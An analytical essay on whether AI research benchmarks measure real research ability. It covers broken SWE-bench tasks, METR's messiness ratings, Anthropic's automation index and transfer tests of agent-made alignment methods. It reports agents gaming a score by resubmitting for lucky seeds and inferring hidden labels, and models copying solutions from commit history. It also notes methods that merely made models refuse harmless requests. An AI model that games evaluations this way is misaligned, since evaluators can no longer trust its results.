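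An automatic filter first flagged 286 possibly broken tasks. AI agents then examined these by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI separately had five experienced engineers examine each flagged task, and they found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%.

The faults were of four kinds:

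- Overly strict tests reject working solutions because of details that the instructions never mention.
- Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Low-coverage tests miss part of the requested work, so incomplete solutions can pass.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low coverage makes scores too high, while the other three usually make them too low. The engineers identified low coverage as the most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on failed attempts, which are a poor way to find tasks that models pass when they shouldn't.

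The benchmark's pass rate is another reason to suspect false passes. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10.3% of the benchmark. That is slightly more than even the engineers' figure for low coverage. Models may have guessed some of the missing requirements or, as Artificial Analysis found, copied solutions from the commit history. OpenAI may also have counted some tasks as broken that a good programmer could still solve.

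OpenAI explains that developers wrote these issues and code changes to collaborate with each other, often over long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Each issue started a conversation, and the tests checked the particular change that came out of it. When a benchmark keeps the issue and the tests but drops the conversation, the agent has to meet requirements that the developers settled in the missing part. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

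OpenAI's earlier audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, also bears on METR's merge study. It found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed. These faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 issues and found one valid change that the tests had rejected. If wrongful rejections are more common than that small check suggests, the true gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than METR measured.

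Research code has the same problem. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in an older version of their reproduction benchmark, including wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already stored in the files. Most of these flaws became apparent only when agents were good enough to reach the end of the tasks. Scores on realistic research tasks may therefore be too low because of errors in the tasks or too high because of shortcuts.

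Realism alone does not make a score valid. An invented task can have instructions and tests that agree, because the same person wrote both, but that clarity also makes it resemble a training task. FrontierCode tries to get both realism and reliable scoring by having maintainers write the tasks. Each maintainer tries to pass their own task with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference one to check that the grader accepts it. Cognition reports 81% fewer scoring errors than in SWE-bench Pro, though this comes from its own analysis. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, over 6,000 hours in total, and a machine learning task would also need computing time for every trial solution.

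## Comparing the tasks with a sample of real research work

Task makers often call their tasks realistic because experienced people wrote them. An evaluator can test this claim by comparing the tasks with a sample of real research work. The comparison shows how much of that work the tasks cover and whether agents that do well on the tasks also do well on real research.

### The procedure in order

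The order of the steps matters because an evaluator who starts by looking for work that a program can grade will end up with a sample that resembles the tasks.

1. Name the body of work that the score should stand for. "Machine learning research" is too vague to sample. "Everything the training team at one company did from January to June" is specific enough, and it also limits how widely the evaluator can apply the result.
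2. Draw a random sample from project records before asking which items a program could grade. Experiment logs, code changes, meeting notes and chat messages each miss some of the work, so it helps to combine them. The sample should include projects that failed or that someone dropped.
3. Rate the sampled items and the test tasks on the same features, such as how clear the goal is and whether a mistake can be undone. Raters should see the two kinds mixed together and should not know how agents scored.
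4. Try to turn each sampled item into a self-contained task. Record every item that can't become one, with the reason.
5. Run the same agents on the test tasks and on the sampled work. People who know the projects should grade whatever a program can't.

The technology writer Ramez Naam describes what goes wrong when evaluators skip the second step. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks are biased towards cut-and-dried tasks because success or failure must be judged mechanically. Starting from published papers, as ResearchGym's makers did, similarly biases benchmarks towards projects that succeeded.

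For the last step, the evaluator has to restore each project's files and messages to their state when the work began, because later records may contain the answer. Internal records are seldom public, so this work is also fairly safe from contamination, unless a developer trains its models on its own code and documents. A few extra agents make the comparison much stronger, because three agents will rank in the same order on both sets by chance one time in six, but five agents only one time in 120.

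### METR's messiness ratings

METR has tried parts of this procedure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated METR's own test tasks on 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents. Of the rated tasks, 97 came from HCAST. They cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven were machine learning engineering tasks from RE-Bench, of eight hours each.

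Two contractors and a researcher marked each of 16 features as present or absent, and the number present was the task's messiness score. The features fall into five rough groups.

| What the features concern | Features |
|---|---|
| The cost of mistakes | A limited resource; a state that is hard to reset; a likely mistake that can't be undone |
| The surroundings | An environment that changes by itself; effects whose cause is hard to identify; opponents that exploit weak play; coordination in real time |
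| Scoring and feedback | Scoring that is not fully automatic; scoring rules that are partly hidden; requirements that are only implied; no supplied way to check an answer |
| The problem | A real-life source, without simplification; a novel situation; a need to gather information |
| The agent itself | A need to modify itself or build itself a tool; a need to improve its own general performance |

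A task counts as having irreversible mistakes if a practitioner at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their achievable score in the first half of their working time. A task has implied requirements if a solution could satisfy the instructions and still be useless, and the scoring would catch this. For example, an agent asked for a small, accurate language model might deliver one that takes a minute to produce each token.

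METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. This range is an informed guess, since they did not rate a sample of real papers. If it is right, every task in METR's set is less messy than any paper-writing project.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1%, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. It is unclear whether the 8.1% means percentage points, because the paper defines the underlying measure in one place as observed success minus predicted success and in another as that difference divided by predicted success.

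An evaluator can't use this slope to predict how well agents would write papers. If the figure means percentage points, moving from 3.2 to 9 would lower success by 47 points, and moving to 15 would lower it by 96, which is impossible for any agent that starts below 96%. METR has no tasks above 8 that would show where the trend stops being linear.

The total also doesn't show which features a task has. One task might score 3 because its budget is limited, its state is hard to reset and an irreversible mistake is likely. Another might score 3 because it is novel, requires gathering information and offers no way to check the answer. These two tasks share no messiness features, so an evaluator should compare the test tasks and the sample feature by feature.

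Kwa and colleagues also note a bias in how they chose the features. They picked ones they thought would trouble agents, which to some extent selects for the weaknesses of early-2025 models. The ratings may predict less well for models released much earlier or later.

They also found a case where extra mess seemed to help an agent. In a task about finding a fact in a collection of research documents, they replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes with the scrambled version and 24 with the original. OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time with the scrambled version and 34% with the original. In the original, it often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more widely. With only about 100 runs, chance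 could explain the difference in o1's scores, but a change that doubles the time people need does not have to hurt an agent.

### The dispute over the headline result

Kwa and colleagues split the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and plotted each model's success on both. Models did better on the cleaner half, but success rose at a similar rate on both, with no visible plateau on the messier half. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025.

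In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin says METR drew attention to the wrong result. He notes that no model in METR's chart exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks. METR itself says that messiness captures differences between its tasks and hard real-world tasks, so Witkin considers the messier half more realistic and argues for treating it as METR's main result. He adds that METR's work would have had much less impact if it had led with that chart.

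METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before Transformer published them, but in its paper Kwa and colleagues accept that agents do worse on messier tasks. They are more confident in the rate of growth than in any particular model's time horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction. They also say that accurate forecasts may require more realistic benchmarks.

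The 30% ceiling and the 40-point rise are compatible because Witkin's ceiling covers messy tasks of all lengths, while the rise covers only short ones. Success can't start below zero, so a 40-point rise means that models solved at least 40% of the short tasks in the messier half by May 2025. Messier tasks in METR's set tend to be longer, so some of the low score on the messier half comes from length.

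Witkin's choice of which result to lead with is better for estimating what agents can do now, because the messier half is closer to real work. The similarity between the halves is more useful for estimating how fast agents are improving. If agents scored 20 points lower on the messier half and both scores rose by 40 points in 28 months, the messier half would lag by about 14 months.

However, neither half represents real research. Witkin calls the messier half the most realistic, which is true only in comparison with METR's other tasks. All the tasks in both halves score 8 or less for messiness, so similar progress on the two halves is weak evidence about progress on work that scores between 9 and 15.

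Later evidence also casts doubt on the trend. Naam reports that, in data OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI, agents complete much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark would suggest. He says the length of tasks that agents complete at an 80% success rate within OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. However, four months is a short period, and usage data are not a random sample of work, since employees choose what to give an agent. If they hand over harder jobs as agents improve, measured success will rise more slowly than ability.

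Witkin also raises a contamination problem that affects the comparison of the messier and cleaner halves. He confirmed 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks that METR used. The solutions are public for 11 of those 35 groups, and only the tasks are public for another ten, so 60% of the confirmed groups have public tasks or solutions. If the public tasks are mostly clean, models may have scored higher on the cleaner half partly because they remembered those tasks. An evaluator could check this by comparing unpublished messy and clean tasks.

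### Issues from METR's own code

A major difference between test tasks and project work is how much a person needs to know about the project already, and METR's 16 features do not directly cover it. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge context, which they define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer who fixes a bug may remember similar bugs, know where to look, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

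To measure its effect, they took five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories, all real work its staff had to do. The issues were not public, so models could not have trained on them. The researchers did not select issues that a program could score. Maintainers graded each solution as they would review a colleague's code, giving 1 if it was ready to merge, 0.75 if it had small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

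One issue contained two separate jobs, so there were six tasks. METR timed its maintainers on all six and outside contractors on four.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical resampling step | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
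| One part of the two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write comments in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |

On the two tasks without a contractor's time, which took maintainers 20 and 235 minutes, all three models that METR tested scored zero.

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The lower end comes from the resampling task, where the contractor's work still needed changes before anyone could merge it, so finishing it properly would have taken longer. Without that task, the range is about 14 to 19. Even this range is rough, because it is based on three pairs of times, one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task, and a small error in a five-minute time changes the ratio a lot.

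The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On METR's main tasks, o1 had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes. The maintainers' times of 5 to 20 minutes would therefore predict that o1 does well on all four tasks in the table, but its scores average 0.43. The contractors' times of 69 to 113 minutes would predict success less than half the time. That fits the average but fits the individual tasks poorly, because o1 nearly always succeeded on two and always failed on the other two. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the results are "not inconsistent" with the contractors' times.

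The commenting task is the clearest example of how much context matters. It asked for simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. No model completed it in about 30 runs, though at least one run earned a little partial credit. The hard part was knowing what the comments should contain. A test task that explained each file would remove that difficulty, and the model would only have to type the comments.

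Contractors often had to look up the tools and methods that the code used. The agents didn't need to look up the tools, but they had trouble keeping track of the larger codebase. Their similar results may therefore be partly a coincidence and may not hold for later models. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all from 2024, and newer agents can read far more of a project at once.

Everyone who attempts a self-contained task is a newcomer, so an agent that matches the human participants has matched people in their first hours on a project. In a real research group, the agent would be compared with colleagues who know which runs failed last month and which dataset has an undocumented fault. An evaluator should report whether the human times came from insiders or outsiders, and the sample of real work should include times from the people who did it.

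Witkin uses the 5–18 range as evidence that METR's human times are too long throughout. He suggests that a task that takes METR's contractors five hours might take an engineer with more relevant expertise only one hour. It is plausible that the times are too long, because in recordings of 50 attempts at METR's main tasks, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. But METR designed those tasks to need little context, and Kwa and colleagues think the contractors were much more skilled than the average engineer, which would make the times too short. The ratio from the internal issues therefore should not be applied to time horizons from self-contained tasks.

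People who know a project are expensive, but the test also showed that they grade its work faster and more consistently than outsiders. The scores that different maintainers gave the same work had correlations of 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per solution on average, while contractors took eight.

### Anthropic's inventory of its research work

Five issues are too few to show what a laboratory's researchers spend their time on. Anthropic published a much larger inventory of its own work in September 2026, though for a different purpose. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures, including the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, meant to show the public how much AI research is now done by AI systems.

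*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned each task a level of automation.

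The levels come from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two that matter most for the results. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 has no person in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a system at that level as one that finds a problem, decides what work the problem needs, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

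Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude's role as rater makes these percentages hard to interpret. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. The records may also favour AI, because agents log nearly everything they do, while a researcher's decision to drop an idea may leave no trace. Human raters could measure the size and direction of the error by checking a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

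An inventory like this could be used to decide how much each type of work should count toward the total score in a suite of test tasks. These weights would depend only on how common each type of work is, not on Claude's automation ratings. With 15,000 tasks in 378 categories, the average category has about 40 sampled tasks, enough for a rough estimate of its share. A suite's makers could then see which large categories they had left out. But the inventory has several limits as a source of weights.

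The comparison depends on whether the makers weight research work by number of tasks, time or importance. Suppose a team completes 90 fixes of ten minutes each and one analysis of 15 hours. The fixes are 99% of the tasks but half of the working time. If the analysis decides the direction of the next project, it may deserve more than half the weight.

The mix of work also changes as agents take over parts of it. When agents can run routine experiments easily, people order many more of them, and their share of the records rises. Weights from July 2026 would reflect a laboratory where agents already did much of the work, so they might fit a university group badly.

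A task's level of automation does not directly show whether a program could grade the work, because a person can supervise an agent that leads a task with no clear measure of success. Claude's 26% is therefore not an estimate of how much of Anthropic's research could become self-contained tasks.

Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that existing benchmarks are insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research and that other evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Naam used little Anthropic data because he found it less detailed than OpenAI's. To weight tasks by the inventory, a task maker would need the categories and their shares as well as the headline percentages.

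Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and let them check such figures, but readers may still not see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. An outside evaluator could perhaps treat an inventory the same way, computing the weights inside the company and publishing only broad categories.

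### When 30 of 100 items can become tasks

A hypothetical example shows how much the excluded work can matter. An evaluator samples 100 items from a research group's records and tries to turn each into a self-contained task. The evaluator succeeds with 30 and logs why the other 70 could not be converted.

| Reason for exclusion | Items |
|---|---|
| The work depends on knowledge of the project's history | 25 |
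| Nobody agreed on a measure of success | 20 |
| The experiment needs too much computing | 15 |
| The work depends on talking to other people | 10 |

An agent then solves 60% of the 30 tasks, which is 18 items. If *x* is its success rate on the other 70, its success rate on the whole sample is

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × *x* = 0.18 + 0.70*x*.

The score on the tasks doesn't directly measure *x*. The agent can do anywhere from 18% of the group's work, if it would fail all 70 items, to 88%, if it would succeed at all of them. An evaluator who reports "60%" as the agent's ability at this group's research assumes that *x* is also 0.60, but the reasons in the table suggest that it is lower.

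Testing even a few of the excluded items narrows the 18% to 88% range considerably. Suppose the evaluator picks ten of the 70 at random, restores their project files, lets the agent work on them and has members of the group grade the results. If the agent succeeds at two, *x* is plausibly between about 6% and 51%, which puts success on the whole sample between about 22% and 54%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because this range treats the 60% as exact.

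Some of the ten may be impossible to rerun, for example because they need thousands of GPUs. The evaluator should count these as unknown and let the range widen rather than replace them with easier items.

### Signs of a failed check

Several results should lead an evaluator to stop using the tasks as a stand-in for the work, or to claim less for them.

- The ratings of the tasks and the sample barely overlap. By METR's own estimate, its 2025 tasks would fail this check as a stand-in for writing research papers.
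- Agents change places. If one agent is clearly ahead on the tasks and clearly behind on the sampled work, the tasks are measuring something that the work does not reward.
- The gap between the two scores grows with each new generation of agents. An evaluator can correct for a constant gap, but a growing one may mean that developers are training on similar tasks.
- Agents fail for different reasons. They may run out of time on the tasks, for instance, while on the sampled work they repeat an experiment that the group has already tried.
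- The exclusions are concentrated in one kind of work, such as choosing questions or interpreting unclear results. The tasks then can't support any claim about that kind, however many of them there are.
- The evaluator has no record of the exclusions. In that case nobody can tell whether the tasks cover 30% of the work or 3%.
- People who know the projects disagree about which results were good. The sample then can't confirm or refute the scores on the tasks until they settle on a standard.

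## Testing whether a winning solution works outside the task

An evaluator can run a transfer test on an agent's methods without access to project records. The evaluator applies the best-scoring method, unchanged, to data, models or scales that were not used in the task. If the method still helps, the agent found something that other researchers could use, but if the gain disappears, the agent may have fitted the method to details of the task.

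The evaluator can move away from the task in steps, since a failure means something different at each.

| Where the evaluator applies the method | What a lost gain suggests |
|---|---|
| New data from the same source | The score was lucky, or the agent fitted the test data |
| Data from other sources | The method exploits quirks of the original dataset |
| Another model of similar size | The method depends on something particular to one model |
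| A much larger model | The effect shrinks with scale |
| A production system | The method does not suit the data or training process that a company really uses |

A winning solution's failure on other datasets is stronger evidence against the task than its failure at larger scale, because human researchers who experiment on small models also get results that don't hold for larger ones. Well-chosen synthetic tests can still predict some large-scale results.

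Evaluators also need to define "unchanged", because most training methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that anyone would adjust for a new model. An evaluator who forbids these adjustments will reject good methods, but one who lets the agent redesign the method is running a new search.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic tested one agent-made method on a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels data, and a stronger model trains on those labels with the aim of outperforming its teacher. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

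The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

The teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter model and the student a 4-billion-parameter model, both from the open Qwen family. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

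The human figure is a weak baseline because the two researchers adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, share code and learn from each other's results. The researchers also had only seven days, so they could have worked at most 336 hours between them, even without sleep.

The agents also tried to game the score. They exploited regularities in the data unrelated to the teacher, resubmitted until they got a lucky random seed, and worked out some hidden labels from changes in the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They allowed unlimited submissions, which they admit turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore probably includes some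 luck and fitting to the test data.

### From chat to math, code and production

Wen and colleagues tested two methods from the chat task on judging math answers and computer code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The runner-up scored 0.75 on math, but on code the student did worse than it did with only its weak teacher's help. This method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much poorer on code.

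So at least the agents' best method worked beyond the one chat dataset. But these tests used the same pair of models, so they don't show whether the method would work with other models, including larger ones.

For the production test, the team applied an agent-made method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

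The accounts differ on which method was tested in production. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top performers and list its PGR as 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. If their more detailed report is right, the production test left out the method that had done best on chat, math and code.

The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects the labels before training. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token and did not try letting it reason first. They also concede that, more generally, the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models on which they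 were found.

Both explanations fit the result, and trying better ways to draw out the preferences would help to separate them. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the effect as vanishing in production, which is too strong a conclusion from one trial of one method. Wen and colleagues give the improvement in points but not the ceiling needed to calculate a PGR, so a reader can't tell how much improvement was possible. They also report no result for a human-made method in the same production test.

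### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had better results outside the task. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), compliance with disguised harmful requests, and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing.

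For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53%, but it scores zero. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

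Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three new settings:

- On a withheld benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, some from other model families, a selected method kept its advantage on that benchmark.
- In audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents multi-turn scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the result, the selected method did better than the untrained model in almost every case.

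The method was selected from among the leaders by its score on the withheld benchmark, so the larger-model results on that benchmark are slightly less independent than they look. The Petri audits played no part in the selection, so they are more independent evidence.

The audits also suggest that moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top did little to improve the model. Lower audit scores are better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't rule out small further gains. But an evaluator who compared agents by scores near the top of that leaderboard could be ranking them on differences that hardly matter outside the benchmarks.

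The methods may have had side effects too. Chen and colleagues rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were small and the check could miss drops of around ten points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

### The human comparison and the production checkpoint

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas covering seven failures. The ideas came from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

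The humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then implemented without giving them a chance to revise it after seeing the results. Revision matters a lot under a geometric mean, because a proposal that neglects one benchmark scores zero even if one more attempt would have fixed it. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' figure, by contrast, is the best of about 150 attempts.

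The choice of summary also affects how large the agents' lead over the humans appears. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over the best methods from several runs, and the humans closed 20%, averaged over all their ideas. Anthropic puts the best agent method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

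Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to improve a production-grade model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. They tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

In this success, the agents searched directly on the Opus checkpoint and used a Petri audit as their score. Nobody took a method that had won on a small model and applied it to Opus, so the result was not a transfer test and does not offset the failure on Sonnet 4.

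### Why the outcomes differed

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Score during the search | One chat task | Three to five benchmarks, or subsets of one, for each failure |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for the test items | A trained model |
| Models during the search | One teacher and one student | One model for each failure |
| New data | Math and code | A withheld benchmark and Petri audits |
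| Larger models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Open models up to 4.7 times larger |
| Production model | Method brought from a small model | Search on the model itself |

Part of the difference is that the August study did not include the hardest step in the April study. The August methods might also have failed if the team had moved them from a 2-billion-parameter model to a commercial one.

The variety of benchmarks is the best-supported explanation for the August study's success on new data, because Chen and colleagues tested it. They had one team of agents work on prompt injection, scored on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

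They repeated the test on disguised harmful requests with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero. Some methods had only made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

Variety is not always necessary, since the best April method came from a single task and still did well on math. It may matter more when a single score is easy to raise, for example by refusing everything.

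The variety of models used in the search explains much less of the difference between the two studies' results. The August agents also searched on one model per failure, yet their methods worked on larger models. Searching on several models might have helped in April, but neither study tried it.

Held-out tests can reveal that a method doesn't transfer, but they can't make it transfer. They can also help researchers choose which method to take further, as the August team did. That choice can't explain the main result, because the top-scoring methods had beaten the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks before the team chose one. Hiding the test questions may have helped by removing some ways to game the score, but the team did not test this separately.

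The problems themselves may have contributed to the difference, but nobody has isolated their effect. Many of the August failures have well-known remedies. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Weak-to-strong supervision has no such standard remedy, and a method can depend on how clearly the strong model already represents the right answer. The August team also set an easier goal, because beating an untrained model is easier than improving on a production training process. Rerunning the weak-to-strong problem with methods scored on several datasets would show how much of the difference came from the design.

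### The missing human rate

Human-made methods also often fail to transfer, so an evaluator needs to compare agents' methods with human methods from the same task before calling the task artificial. If agents' methods work elsewhere three times in ten and human methods four times in ten, that would suggest that the problem is hard to generalize from, whereas a human rate of nine in ten would suggest that the agents fitted the task in a way that people did not.

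Small samples won't settle whether agents' and humans' methods work outside the task at different rates. With ten methods from each group, chance would produce a gap at least as large as three agent successes against seven human ones about 18% of the time, even if the true rates were equal. Neither Anthropic study reports how often human methods work outside the task. The April study used human-tuned methods as a baseline on each dataset, and the August study compared the human ideas with the agents' on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing.

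The two groups also need similar numbers of attempts, because luck raises the best score more when there are more attempts. The best of 150 equally good methods will beat the average by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise, and the best of four by about one. New data removes this luck, so the agents' winner, chosen from more attempts, will lose more of its apparent gain even if agents and humans do equally good work. An evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the best few methods from each group with new random seeds before the transfer test and using those scores as the starting point.

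A new setting can also be so easy that almost any solution works there. *MechRL* (2026) trained a program to find circuits in a language model, and checked for this problem by comparing the trained program with one that started from scratch on the same new behaviour. When the two programs' circuits reproduced the behaviour equally well, the circuit from the program that started from scratch was much larger.

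*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in invented worlds, gave one agent the program from an earlier investigation and had another start without it, with the same budget and random noise. Both agents investigated a related world, which shared the earlier world's mechanism, and a control world, which did not. Across 35 studies of nine models, agents solved the related world six times with the program and four times without it. They solved the control world once without the program and never with it. The difference is too small to show much, partly because the earlier investigation had succeeded in only six of the studies.

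### A protocol to fix before the search

Researchers who define transfer after seeing the results can usually find a definition that the method meets. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) shows the value of committing early. The researchers registered a prediction that only about 35% of an agent's network designs would work across different kinds of data, but all 41 did, each with a loss of under 1%.

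But a small loss is a weak criterion, because a design that makes no difference anywhere also meets it. In the same study, searching for new designs helped on ordinary text, but on molecules it did worse than tuning the settings. A definition of transfer should therefore require a gain over existing methods in the new setting.

An evaluator could fix the following before any agent starts.

1. Freeze the method. Record the code, list the settings that may change, and set a budget for tuning them. Existing methods get the same budget.
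2. Choose the new settings. Chen and colleagues required a withheld benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the scored ones but a different kind of data. For example, a model that lies under pressure and one that lies because a user told it to have different faults, and a cure for one need not work on the other. Harder questions from the original source are not enough, because in the April study some tricks that exploited the math and code datasets worked on those as well.
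3. Set a threshold. One choice is that the method must keep at least half of its lead over the best existing method. In the April study, the best agent method led by 0.74 on chat and by about 0.24 on code, so it kept roughly a third of its lead and would fail on code. Its raw PGR fell only by about half, which makes the result look better.
4. Run the controls. Put human-made methods through the same settings, include a version that starts from scratch, and add an unrelated setting where the method should not help.
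5. Plan enough runs to detect the threshold. If production runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point gain takes about 16 runs with the method and 16 without. An evaluator who can afford only one of each should record a small difference as inconclusive.
6. Keep one test for the end. Anyone who uses a withheld benchmark to choose between methods needs another to judge the one chosen. A commenter on the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* kept such a test set and also told Claude that it was the true goal, in the hope of discouraging useless fitting to the visible score.
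7. Report every setting and every method tested, including the failures, with human and agent results side by side.

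## Using unpublished research questions in place of invented tasks

A transfer test can show afterward that an artificial task produced nothing useful. A shadow evaluation avoids much of the artificiality from the start, because the agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced the method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in their 2026 essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the idea came from the paper's coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and that a team at Princeton University refined it.

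### Two questions and six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One, from a group that includes David Africa of the UK institute, is about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour a language model shows. The agent had to find out whether personas can be broken into separate traits, measured, and controlled by changing the model's parameters. It also had to test whether the traits affect some behaviour it had not trained for.

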